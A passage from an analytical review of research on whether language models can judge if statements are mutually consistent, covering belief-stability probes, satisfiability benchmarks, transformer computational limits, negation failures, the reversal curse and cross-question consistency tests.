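x ranges over every other claim that the model doesn't reject, P(A | x) is the probability of A given x, and t is the lowest probability among the claims that count as the model's beliefs. If there are four such claims x, and the probability of the belief about Oslo stays above t given three of them but falls below t given the fourth, "Oslo is in Sweden", the belief's stability is 3/4.

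To estimate P(A | x), Dies and colleagues probed the activations for sentences of the form "Given x, A". Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. In 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more under repeated challenges in conversation than more stable beliefs that had similar probabilities on their own. Stability therefore gives information about behaviour that a single probability does not.

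The readings were rarely exactly coherent, but small adjustments, typically between 0.015 and 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, usually made them so. Some of this coherence may come from the probes. Dies and colleagues trained the probe for "Given x, A" on labels they derived from a logic of conditional statements, so the labels already contained part of the pattern they were testing for.

High stability is also ambiguous. Someone who supposes that Oslo is in Sweden should stop thinking, under that supposition, that it is in Norway. A model that didn't treat the two claims as incompatible would keep its belief about Norway and score higher. Stability therefore measures how firmly a model holds a belief, which could be because it has ruled out the alternatives or because it doesn't treat them as incompatible with the belief.

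### False, unlikely and impossible

"Paris is in Japan" is false but could have been true, whereas "The ball is wholly red and not red" could not have been. Judging compatibility depends on this difference, because statements that are merely false can be compatible with one another, unlike contradictory ones.

The probabilities that models give to sentences are a poor guide to whether the events described are possible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. For example, models could give a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from a brake than from an explorer. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that differences between models' activations distinguish categories such as "improbable" and "impossible" better than output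 probabilities do, and that these differences reflect how people sort the same sentences.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, August 2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to label 85 statements, based on 17 philosophical cases, as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. One statement describes an object that is completely red and, at the same time and in the same way, not red. Its coherent counterpart describes an object with one red side and one side that isn't red. The model was right 55 per cent of the time and called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including eight of the 17 coherent ones.

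A probe did better at separating the coherent statements from the rest. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, peaked at 79 per cent in layer 18, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Lee kept all versions of a case in either the training set or the test set, so the probe was never tested on a reworded version of a case it had trained on. Classifiers that used only the length of the text or the words in it reached at most 54 per cent.

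Lee warns that the results come from one small model and don't establish a single concept of impossibility or show that the model uses the information. Every coherent statement was also written as a counterpart for comparison, so the probe may have detected something else about how such statements are written. The "incoherent" group included puzzles that aren't impossible, such as whether a ship is still the same ship after someone replaces every plank. The study is evidence that activations register some kind of incoherence, but it had no category for ordinary falsehoods like "Paris is in Japan", so it leaves open whether that signal differs from the one for falsehood.

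### Truth, plausibility or agreement with text

A truth probe might detect how plausible a sentence is, or whether it agrees with the training text, rather than whether it is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for its own probes.

Several controls count against the explanation that the general direction tracks plausibility rather than truth. The most important is negation. "Paris is not in Japan" is true although it pairs Paris with an unlikely country, and the direction classifies such statements correctly in the middle layers. Another control comes from the role-playing study, which used a probe trained to separate falsehoods that people of some past era believed from falsehoods they would have rejected. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the model's activations seem to encode believability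 and truth as different properties.

Vicidomini tested whether a probe might only be recognising the last word. When every sentence ends with a full stop, the probe reads the activation at the same token whether the sentence is true or false, and at the embedding stage it scores exactly at chance. Without the full stop, the average score at that stage was 0.534, because the words themselves affected the result. Bao and colleagues' probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. This shows that the distinction came from the trained model and not from the probes, but it doesn't help to separate truth from plausibility, since a random network represents neither.

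It is harder to rule out that probes track agreement with training text rather than truth. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. This is a bigger problem for claims that models have beliefs about the world than for claims that they can judge compatibility, because a state that follows common opinion can still reverse when a statement is negated.

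One way to test whether a model tracks truth is to train it on text that asserts something false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that did this. On multiple-choice questions, truth probes often classified the implanted falsehoods as true. But they also tended to do so before this training, so they may just work badly on that format.

Arithmetic is a better control, since few texts contain any particular sum with several steps. Poulis and colleagues found that, without an instruction to judge correctness, the separation between right and wrong sums faded once sums had two operations, which fits the sceptical reading fairly well. With that instruction, however, a direction learned from sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" also separated true from false statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Word association and common opinion can't easily explain why the same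 direction works for both.

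## Whether models can tell if given statements can all be true

A model could track the truth of single statements and still miss a conflict among statements whose truth it can't know, such as the three about Ana. The direct test is to give it some statements and ask whether they can all be true. Computer scientists have studied the simplest form of this task, called the satisfiability problem (SAT), for decades and know a good deal about how hard it is.

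### The satisfiability problem

A SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which uses "or" to join simple claims or their negations. The list is satisfiable if some way of making the simple claims true or false makes every clause true. Let x be "Ana is at work" and y be "Ben is at work", and take these four clauses:

- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

There are four possible situations, and each one makes a different clause false:

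| Ana at work? | Ben at work? | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | not x or not y |
| yes | no | not x or y |
| no | yes | x or not y |
| no | no | x or y |

The four clauses therefore can't all be true. If we drop "not x or not y", the other three are all true when Ana and Ben are both at work.

Each part of a clause, such as "x" or "not y", is called a literal. Problems with two literals per clause are easy because each clause works as a pair of implications. For example, "x or y" means that if x is false then y is true, and if y is false then x is true. In the example, x leads to y (by "not x or y"), and y leads to "not x" (by "not x or not y"), so x can't be true. But "not x" leads to y (by "x or y"), and y leads to x (by "x or not y"), so x can't be false either. A list of two-literal clauses is unsatisfiable exactly when some claim leads to its own negation and that negation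 leads back to the claim. A program can check for this by following the implications, in time proportional to the length of the list.

With three literals, this method no longer works. If "x or y or z" is true and x is false, we know only that at least one of y and z is true, not which. A program may have to guess, follow the consequences, and go back when it reaches a contradiction. Fifty simple claims have about 10¹⁵ combinations of true and false. Good solvers skip most of them, but no known method avoids very long searches in the worst case.

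Three-literal SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, in this case by going through the clauses. "Complete" means that a program can quickly translate any other problem in NP into this one. The translation works because clauses can describe every step of a checking procedure, and a program can split long clauses into short ones by adding new claims. For example, it can replace "a or b or c or d" with "a or b or z" and "not z or c or d", where z is a new claim. The same method can't reduce three-literal clauses to two literals, because splitting "a or b or c" leaves another clause of three.

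A fast method for three-literal SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. In November 2026, AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still called P ≠ NP a conjecture. Four days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, also treated the question as open.

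NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many three-literal problems are easy. For random ones, the difficulty depends mostly on the number of clauses per simple claim, α. A random three-literal clause rules out one-eighth of all combinations, so with n claims the average number of solutions is

2ⁿ × (7/8)^(αn)

This falls below 1 when α is greater than about 5.19, so well above that density almost no list is satisfiable. Most lists already become unsatisfiable near 4.26, but the average stays above 1 for longer because a few lists have a huge number of solutions. A solver quickly finds a solution far below 4.26 and a contradiction far above it. The search takes longest near 4.26, which *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) confirmed with a standard solver on lists with 75 claims.

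### What a model can compute in one pass

A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes anything. The number of operations in a single pass grows roughly with the square of the text's length, because attention compares each position with the earlier ones. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm whose running time grows that slowly can decide every three-literal problem, so no transformer can do it in one pass, however it was trained.

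Merrill and Sabharwal proved a tighter limit in 2023. They showed that anything a transformer with realistic numerical precision computes in one pass can also be computed by a fixed-depth circuit whose gates can test whether enough of their inputs are on. Most theorists doubt that such circuits can solve every two-literal problem, because chains of implications can be arbitrarily long. One layer might combine "x leads to y" and "y leads to z" into "x leads to z", and the next might combine those results, doubling the length of chain covered each time. Seven rounds would cover a chain of 128 links, but with any fixed number of layers, some chains would be too long for this method.

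Written steps relax these limits, because each token the model writes allows another pass. If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the problem's length (polynomially), a transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including two-literal SAT. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) cites a proof by Pan and colleagues that a transformer can decide three-literal SAT by writing out its deductions and backtracking from dead ends. The hardest problems might still require impossibly long text. Such proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

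Some conflicts are also hard to detect because they depend on every statement at once. In an example adapted from *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), people sit in a circle and each votes yes or no. For each pair of neighbours, a statement says whether they voted the same way or differently. The statements can all be true only if the number that say "differently" is even. Changing any one statement to its opposite reverses the answer, so a model has to consider them all rather than look for a suspicious pair. Earlier theoretical work found that transformers have trouble learning functions like this one reliably, though He and colleagues warn that this finding doesn't set a strict limit for current models.

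### A test with matched pairs

Zhang, Chen and Chen tested 12 models, including GPT-5, o1, DeepSeek's reasoning model and several versions of Claude. They began with random lists of three-literal clauses, each list covering 75 claims. Most models answered "satisfiable" regardless of the list's contents, so they were almost always right at 3.5 clauses per claim, where nearly every list is satisfiable, and almost always wrong at 5 or more, where nearly every list is unsatisfiable. Only GPT-5 and o1 did much better than the rest.

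To remove the advantage of a fixed answer, the researchers built pairs. They took an unsatisfiable list and made one small edit that rendered it satisfiable, preferably by adding or removing a single "not". In the example about Ana and Ben, changing "not x or not y" to "not x or y" is enough, and so is deleting the clause. A model scores only if it gets both members of the pair right. The effect on some simple strategies is large:

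| Strategy | Single answers right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "satisfiable" | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Get all satisfiable lists right, and 60% of the others | 80% | 60% |

With five or ten claims, the models got most pairs right. At 25 claims, models without reasoning training typically got less than 20 per cent right. Their preference for "satisfiable" made them do worse than guessing at random. GPT-5, a model from 2025, got 79 per cent right at 25 claims. At 50 claims it got 35 per cent, but that figure is unreliable because only about a fifth of its runs finished in time.

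Two-literal lists gave a better result for the strongest model. GPT-5 did well on them all the way up to 50 claims, the largest size tested, while DeepSeek's model faltered at 25 and Claude Opus 4 got almost no pairs right beyond ten. (Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that several models did very well above 50, but they didn't run that test.)

They also translated the three-literal lists into two other problems that have the same answer. One is whether a small set of points in a network can touch every link, and the other is whether some objects can fit into a box. Across all the models, the answer to a list matched the answer to its network version 75.3 per cent of the time and its packing version 80.2 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the models recognise the structure the problems share, because a model that always says "yes" would agree with itself every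 time, and most of these models leaned that way. GPT-5's results are more informative, and they are evidence against this. At 25 claims, it got 79 per cent of pairs right as lists of clauses and only about 27 per cent as networks.

### Failures of search and failures to understand

A model that wrongly judges whether 50 claims can all be true might not understand "or" and "not". Or it might understand every claim but fail to complete the search for a way they could all be true, as most people would if they couldn't write anything down. Only the first kind of failure would support the view that models use words without representing propositions.

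Problems with two and three literals use the same words and differ only in how much search they require, so GPT-5's success with two literals suggests that its trouble with three was mostly a matter of search. Claude Opus 4's results can't be explained in the same way, although two-literal problems also require some bookkeeping to follow long chains of implications.

If models fail because the problems require search, they should do worst on those that require the most. Verma tested this with two families of unsatisfiable lists that look much alike and have nearly the same number of clauses per claim. A standard solver met about three and a half times as many dead ends in the harder family with 24 claims, and about 50 times as many with 60 claims. Llama 3.3 did 20 points better on the easier family and Mistral Large 3 did 17 points better, as the search explanation predicts, but Llama 4 did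 32 points worse. Random lists with six clauses per claim were the easiest unsatisfiable lists for the solver, yet Llama 3.3 got only 27 per cent of them right, Mistral Large 3 got 2 per cent and Llama 4 got 0 per cent.

This tests the search explanation only mildly, because the lists had just 12 to 30 claims, and the two families don't differ so much at that size. But another of Verma's experiments is hard to reconcile with any real search. It used the pigeonhole problem, in which each of n + 1 pigeons must have its own hole but there are only n holes. Llama 3.3 correctly called every standard version unsatisfiable. Verma then renamed the claims and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't change the logic, and the model's accuracy fell from 100 to 7 per cent. The model had probably recognised a famous problem from its appearance. Llama 4 got none of the standard versions right and 7 per cent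 of the shuffled ones, so its results couldn't show a similar fall.

Rewording a problem also keeps the amount of search constant. In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models the same problems in mathematical notation, in a bare numerical format for solvers, and as stories about which cookies would make each of several friends happy. Every model did best with the mathematical notation and worst with the stories. Since the underlying problem was identical, the drop must come from reading the clauses or keeping track of them. The drop was much smaller for o3-mini, the best model in the study, than for open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. These models were from 2025, and the problems were small, with 3 to 16 claims. Even so, the hardest tasks included finding a smallest group of clauses that can't all be true, which someone needs to explain *why* a set of statements conflicts.

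A more recent test separates knowing that a solution exists from finding one. In May 2026, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, gave 12 models 329 puzzles about such things as seating plans, graphs and number patterns. The model had to say whether the puzzle had a solution and, if so, supply one. In a second round it could write programs and run a solver. These are some of the results, in percentages:

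| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right, without tools | 79.0 | 56.8 | 72.0 |
| Whole answer right, without tools | 66.9 | 42.6 | 18.5 |
| Verdict right, with tools | 94.2 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Whole answer right, with tools | 80.9 | 77.5 | 70.5 |

A model that always answered "yes" would have got about 69 per cent of the verdicts right, because that share of the puzzles had a solution. This makes the scores without tools less impressive than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely beat 69 per cent and recognised only 17 per cent of the impossible puzzles, possibly because it ran without extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 did better, but only by ten points.

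The models' scores with tools are the best evidence of how well they understand the puzzles. A solver can do the searching, but the model has to turn the puzzle's sentences into constraints, and if it misreads "at most one" or "not adjacent", the solver will solve the wrong problem. With a solver, all three models got more than 90% of verdicts right, so most of their earlier errors were probably failures of search. The models may also be more capable than their scores suggest, because Pati and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least one leading model had failed.

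GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models. Newer systems at Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Aaronson reported in November. A correct proof shows that the axioms and the denial of the theorem can't all be true, so the newest systems can evidently recognise some very deep incompatibilities. But a system can fail any number of times before it finds a proof, so these proofs don't show how often the systems would be right about an arbitrary set of statements.

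Proofs can also reveal mistakes in reasoning, as distinct from failures to search or to understand. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write, check and complete proofs in a very simple logical language. Its sentences have no subject matter, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A program identifies the first real mistake in each proof. Of two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 35 per cent on one fairly basic task and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 per cent. The hardest tasks are still far from solved.

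The models often wrote a faulty step in a proof and then rejected the same step when they saw it alone. Rejecting an inference from A to B means judging that A can be true while B is false. So these models could make that judgement but didn't apply it while writing a longer proof. People make this sort of mistake too. It is a serious weakness in a system meant to check contracts, but it gives little reason to think the system doesn't understand A and B.

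### Contradictory premises

In most of these tests, the prompt tells the model to look for a conflict, but a user who asks a question about a long document usually doesn't. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) tested 16 open models on conflicts that the question didn't mention.

Their simplest problems were chains of rules with meaningless names, such as "If A then B" and "If B then C", followed by the fact that A holds and a question about the last item. The longest chain had 128 steps. Other problems had a four-step chain surrounded by up to 128 irrelevant rules. A third kind had a five-step chain and an extra premise that denied the item reached after the second step, so the premises contradicted one another. The model could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and the researchers counted only "Indeterminate" as correct when the premises conflicted.

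The table gives the range of scores in each group of models, in percentages. I have added what a program would score if it answered "True" to everything:

| Problem | Correct answer | Seven instruction-tuned models | Nine reasoning models | Always "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 128 steps | True | 100 | 70–100 | 100 |
| Most irrelevant rules tested | True | 80–100 | 65–100 | 100 |
| Contradictory premises | Indeterminate | 0–0.3 | 7.5–72.5 | 0 |

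The instruction-tuned models score almost exactly the same as the program. These scores therefore can't distinguish a model that follows 128 steps from one that answers "True" whenever a question looks like this, though Islam and colleagues conclude that long chains are not a major obstacle. They could have told the two apart by including chains whose last item doesn't follow from the premises.

The failure on contradictory premises is also ambiguous, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. They did not instruct the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and "True" is a defensible answer because contradictory premises entail every statement. A model that answered "True" may have failed to detect the conflict, or it may have detected it and still given the answer the chain implied. Asking the models whether the premises could all be true would have distinguished these cases.

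The reasoning models' results are more informative. These models answered "Indeterminate" in up to 72.5 per cent of these cases, but rarely when the premises were consistent, so they were responding to something about the conflict. They could also write thousands of tokens before answering, whereas the other models were limited to 128 and told to answer in one word. This difference fits the theory about written steps, although the two groups also differ in training. The test included no leading commercial models.

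### Statements in ordinary language

Most real documents contain ordinary statements, not clauses about x and y. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were already outdated, to rate the consistency of pairs of ordinary statements from 0 to 10, a hundred times for each pair. The ratings were mostly sensible, and GPT-4's varied more when the relation between the statements was unclear.

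Huntsman also compared GPT-4's ratings with an expert's, using statements about a 1988 incident in which the captain of the American warship USS *Vincennes* had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a fighter or an airliner. He concludes that GPT-4 did better than the expert, based on the four pairs of statements on which they differed most. One pair was "Track 4131 was an F-14" and "Track 4131 was taking off". The expert had recognised that these are compatible, but had marked them as inconsistent for technical reasons to do with the model of the captain's decision. The same is true of another of the four pairs, so the comparison is weak evidence that GPT-4's judgement was better.

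A scale from 0 to 10 also mixes two questions, whether statements can both be true and how well they support each other. Only the second is a matter of degree. "Track 4131 was a commercial airliner" and "Track 4131 was not responding to verbal warnings" are logically compatible, however well or poorly they support each other. Huntsman wants the ratings for a method that weighs whole sets of claims for coherence, where degrees of fit are useful, but the ratings don't directly measure whether a model can recognise a contradiction.

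Rating statements in pairs would miss conflicts that arise only among three or more. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan gave models sets of claims, usually about 30 at a time, and asked for the largest group that could all be true. They built the sets from two collections of factual claims, VitaminC and FEVER. In the sets from VitaminC, which draws on small edits to Wikipedia articles, they planted two to six pairs of contradictory claims. In the sets from FEVER, they mixed false claims with the evidence against them.

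They compared two ways of using the same model. In one, the model received the whole set and returned the claims to keep. In the other, a program had it check various subsets for consistency and used the results to find each conflict. Suppose the only conflict in a set of 30 is between "Ana spent all of Monday in Rome" and "Ana had lunch in Paris on Monday". The program has the model check each half of the set. If the two claims are in different halves, each half is consistent, so the program keeps one half and removes claims from the other until the conflict disappears. Repeating this narrows the conflict to the two claims, and the program can then delete just one of them. The number of checks grows slowly with the size of the set, whereas checking every pair among 30 claims would take 435.

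These are the percentages of valid claims that survived:

| Model | VitaminC, all at once | VitaminC, stepwise | FEVER, all at once | FEVER, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.7 | 95.7 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.0 | 99.0 | 82.1 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6 | 99.5 | 97.5 | 98.0 |

Most models given the whole set at once removed the contradictions but also removed many good claims. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on VitaminC, where it should have removed about a third of the claims it kept. But when the same model answered questions about subsets, its judgements led to an almost perfect result. It could recognise the conflicts but was bad at finding them all at once without changing anything else.

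The stepwise method isn't always better. Opus 4.6 did slightly better without it on FEVER. On a set of conflicting search results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept more of the good material with the method, but also more of the bad. Each planted conflict in VitaminC is between two claims, so a high score there doesn't show that a model would notice a conflict among three statements when every pair is compatible, as in the example about Ana.

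## Whether a model's own answers are consistent, and what inconsistency shows

A model that can recognise a conflict among statements in a prompt may still contradict itself. It often answers related questions in separate conversations, and nothing in its computation ensures that those answers agree. Whether, and how strongly, such contradictions suggest that models don't represent propositions depends on why they happen.

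### Early models and the word "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave early language models sentences with a gap to fill. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot". It also completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". Across several collections of facts, the models ranked the possible words in much the same order whether or not the sentence was negated (the correlation was usually above 0.85).

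Adding "not" changed the first choice of the larger version of BERT in at least 45 per cent of cases in every collection, and sometimes the new answer was correct, as when it wrote that Lexus is not owned by Ferrari. The models also could not leave the gap blank.

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, objected that "Birds cannot fly" makes sense when said in front of some ostriches, and that a sentence on its own doesn't give a model that context. They therefore included context in the text the model had to complete, as in "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to". In many of their examples, the excluded verb was the one to which the model gave the highest probability for that person, so a model that ignored "doesn't" would tend to repeat it. Their best model, a relative of BERT with extra training on Wikipedia sentences, repeated an excluded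 activity about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent when the first sentence affirmed the activity. But the larger BERT, with the same extra training, still repeated the most probable verb in almost 40 per cent of the negated cases, so missing context explains only part of the failure with negation.

Training explains another part of the inconsistency. Kassner and Schütze trained a new copy of BERT to fill in missing words, using artificial text with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It chose the right word in only about 20 per cent of new sentences. After they fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. The network could therefore learn what "not" does, but it had not done so by filling in missing words.

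Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't* reported in 2023 that ChatGPT handled negation better than earlier models. One of the researchers who tested it attributed the improvement to human feedback. But when Kassner told ChatGPT that Alice was not born in Germany and asked whether she was born in Hamburg, it replied that it didn't know.

### Learning that A is B but not that B is A

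A different failure concerns facts that a model has learned in one order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. These are the percentages of questions that the largest version then answered correctly:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
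|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the training text had given a person's name before their description, and the model was then prompted with the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Something similar seems to happen with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name.

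Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" changes what the model computes at A so that it predicts B, but doesn't train it to predict A from B. GPT-4 could infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, so the failure to infer it after training doesn't come from misunderstanding "is".

In the reversal curse, a model doesn't know a consequence of something it has learned, but this is not strictly an inconsistency. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked to name Pfeiffer's son has not contradicted itself, since that answer is compatible with every fact about the family. It would contradict itself only if it named someone else as her only son or denied that Cruise was her son.

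Whether a model fails in this way depends heavily on how it was trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on a reversed task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names left intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. Masked diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a text, are also much less prone to the failure. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) attribute this to shared weights, which store the link between two tokens in a form the model can use whichever comes first.

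A model can answer questions about a fact in both directions without having a single record of it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models trained to predict hidden words. Models trained on "A is B" could answer the reversed question only if training had required them to predict A, and their activations suggested that they had stored "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. A model can therefore give consistent answers because it has learned each one separately, like the traveller with a phrase book in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

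### One question in five forms

In July 2026, Gu and Chen reported a test of whether models answer logically related questions consistently (*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*). They wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. One base question is "Is it true that cats are mammals?" One of its reformulations contains two negations and should also get "yes". Another stacks three negations in front of the claim and should get "no", because two of them cancel out. The model could answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

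GPT-5.4 answered 98.9 per cent of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 86.6 per cent of the families. Turning on its reasoning mode left the total at exactly 86.6, because large gains in some categories cancelled a collapse in another. The table gives the percentage of consistent families, with 50 families in each category:

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
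| "And", "or" and "not" (De Morgan's laws) | 100 | 100 |
| Inference in several steps | 100 | 100 |
| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| "All" and "some" | 92 | 20 |
| "If", "and" and "or" (propositional logic) | 86 | 100 |
| Fallacies with "if" | 84 | 98 |
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |

A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are *correct*. A model that gave the same wrong answer to five equivalent questions would fail, although its answers would agree. The scoring also magnifies small error rates. If a model gets 97 per cent of questions right and its mistakes fall at random, it gets whole families right

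0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4. The mistakes did not fall at random, though. Putting a question into the passive voice hardly affected GPT-5.4, while nested negation defeated it in half of the families. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9 per cent of base questions right and only 60.3 per cent of families. The best result, 96.9 per cent of families, came from o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI had built for reasoning.

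With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in the "all" and "some" category. It made no other mistakes there, so it never answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no", or the reverse. It still contradicted itself about what follows from the premises, because answering "yes" to one version of a question implies that the answer can be determined. Gu and Chen describe this as excessive caution, which seems right, but they didn't establish why it affected only this category.

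### The same answer to opposite questions

A model can also contradict itself by giving the same answer to a question and its negation. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues reported how often this happens. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six collections covering facts, reasoning and images. They counted only questions whose original version the model had answered correctly, so ignorance of the fact can't explain the errors.

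A model contradicts itself if it answers "Madrid" both to "What is the capital of Spain?" and to "What is not the capital of Spain?" When questions were negated in this way, the eight models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, on average across the collections. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 per cent. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right kind, such as another city.

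People hardly ever ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a typo. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but that doesn't rule this out. Their evidence from inside the open models is more useful. In Gemma 3 12B, one attention head gives 36 per cent of its attention to words like "Spain" when the question has no negation. Adding "not" cut this to 9 per cent when the model went on to answer correctly, and from 38 to 17 per cent when it failed. So the model had registered the negation in the failures too, but more weakly. When the researchers removed the contribution of such words through selected heads and doubled the effect of "not" on certain other units, the model's answer changed in 42 per cent of the failures.

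Training could fix much of the problem. Gemma 3 12B was trained on one of the collections to shift further from its original answer when it had been more confident in that answer. On the other five collections, the share of answers that changed rose from 47 to 85 per cent.

### A model that never commits

All these tests count mistakes in what a model asserts, so a model can pass a consistency test by answering "no" to every question. Suppose a researcher supplies some consistent premises and asks whether they entail that Ana is in Rome, then whether they entail that she is not. Only answering "yes" to both would count as a contradiction.

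Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, published in June, set out a way to detect this. Let p(A) be the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the premises entail A, and p(not A) the same for the negation. Then

commitment = p(A) + p(not A)

violation = max(0, commitment − 1)

Any model with a commitment of 1 or less has a violation of zero, however badly it reasons. Mohammad and Hasan therefore also report coverage, the share of problems on which the model clearly favours one side. They require a probability of at least 0.6 for that side and a lead of at least 0.1 over the other. These are the results for four small models on 204 logic problems:

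| Model | Average commitment | Average violation | Coverage | Correct when it took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | 0.03 | 7% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.17 | 31% | 51% |
| Phi-2 | 1.16 | 0.20 | 42% | 57% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.70 | 0.70 | 79% | 35% |

Qwen2.5-3B did by far the best on violations, but it took a side on only about 15 of the 204 problems. TinyLlama took a side on most of them and violated the constraint on every one of those, because it tended to answer "yes" regardless of the question.

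More commitment isn't always better, however, because in 62 of the problems the premises don't settle the matter and the right answer to both questions is "no". A perfect reasoner would have a commitment of 0 on those problems and 1 on the other 142, which averages about 0.70. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.67 but got only 40 per cent of the problems right, so a model's average can be close to ideal by accident. Qwen2.5-3B's low commitment is a fault because the model answered "no" to both questions on over 90 per cent of the problems of every kind, including those that the premises did settle.

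### Several questions about one case

Most contradictions that matter in practice involve more than a statement and its negation. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) introduces 390 case files on subjects such as schedules, access rules and diagnoses. For each case, a model answered sets of about five related questions by saying whether the file entailed a statement, contradicted it or left its truth unknown. A program then checked whether the answers and the case file could all be true together.

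If a file contains only the statement that Ana is in Paris or Rome, a model that labels "Ana is not in Paris" as entailed has made a mistake, but that statement is compatible with the file. The same is true of "Ana is not in Rome". If the model labels both statements as entailed, its answers are inconsistent, because the two statements together contradict the file.

When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question separately, 56 per cent of its sets were consistent, although 80 per cent of its individual answers were correct. Asking it to write out its reasoning raised consistency only to 60 per cent. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question gave 63 per cent. The large improvement, to 94 per cent, came from adding a logic solver that checked each new answer against the earlier ones and sent conflicts back to the model for repair. (The paper also gives a second pair of figures for the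 same model, 62 and 97 per cent, so the size of the gain is clearer than the exact levels.)

An answer of "unknown" commits the model to nothing, so the solver could have raised the score by making the model answer "unknown" more often. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 16 and 19 per cent in the two models for which they report it.

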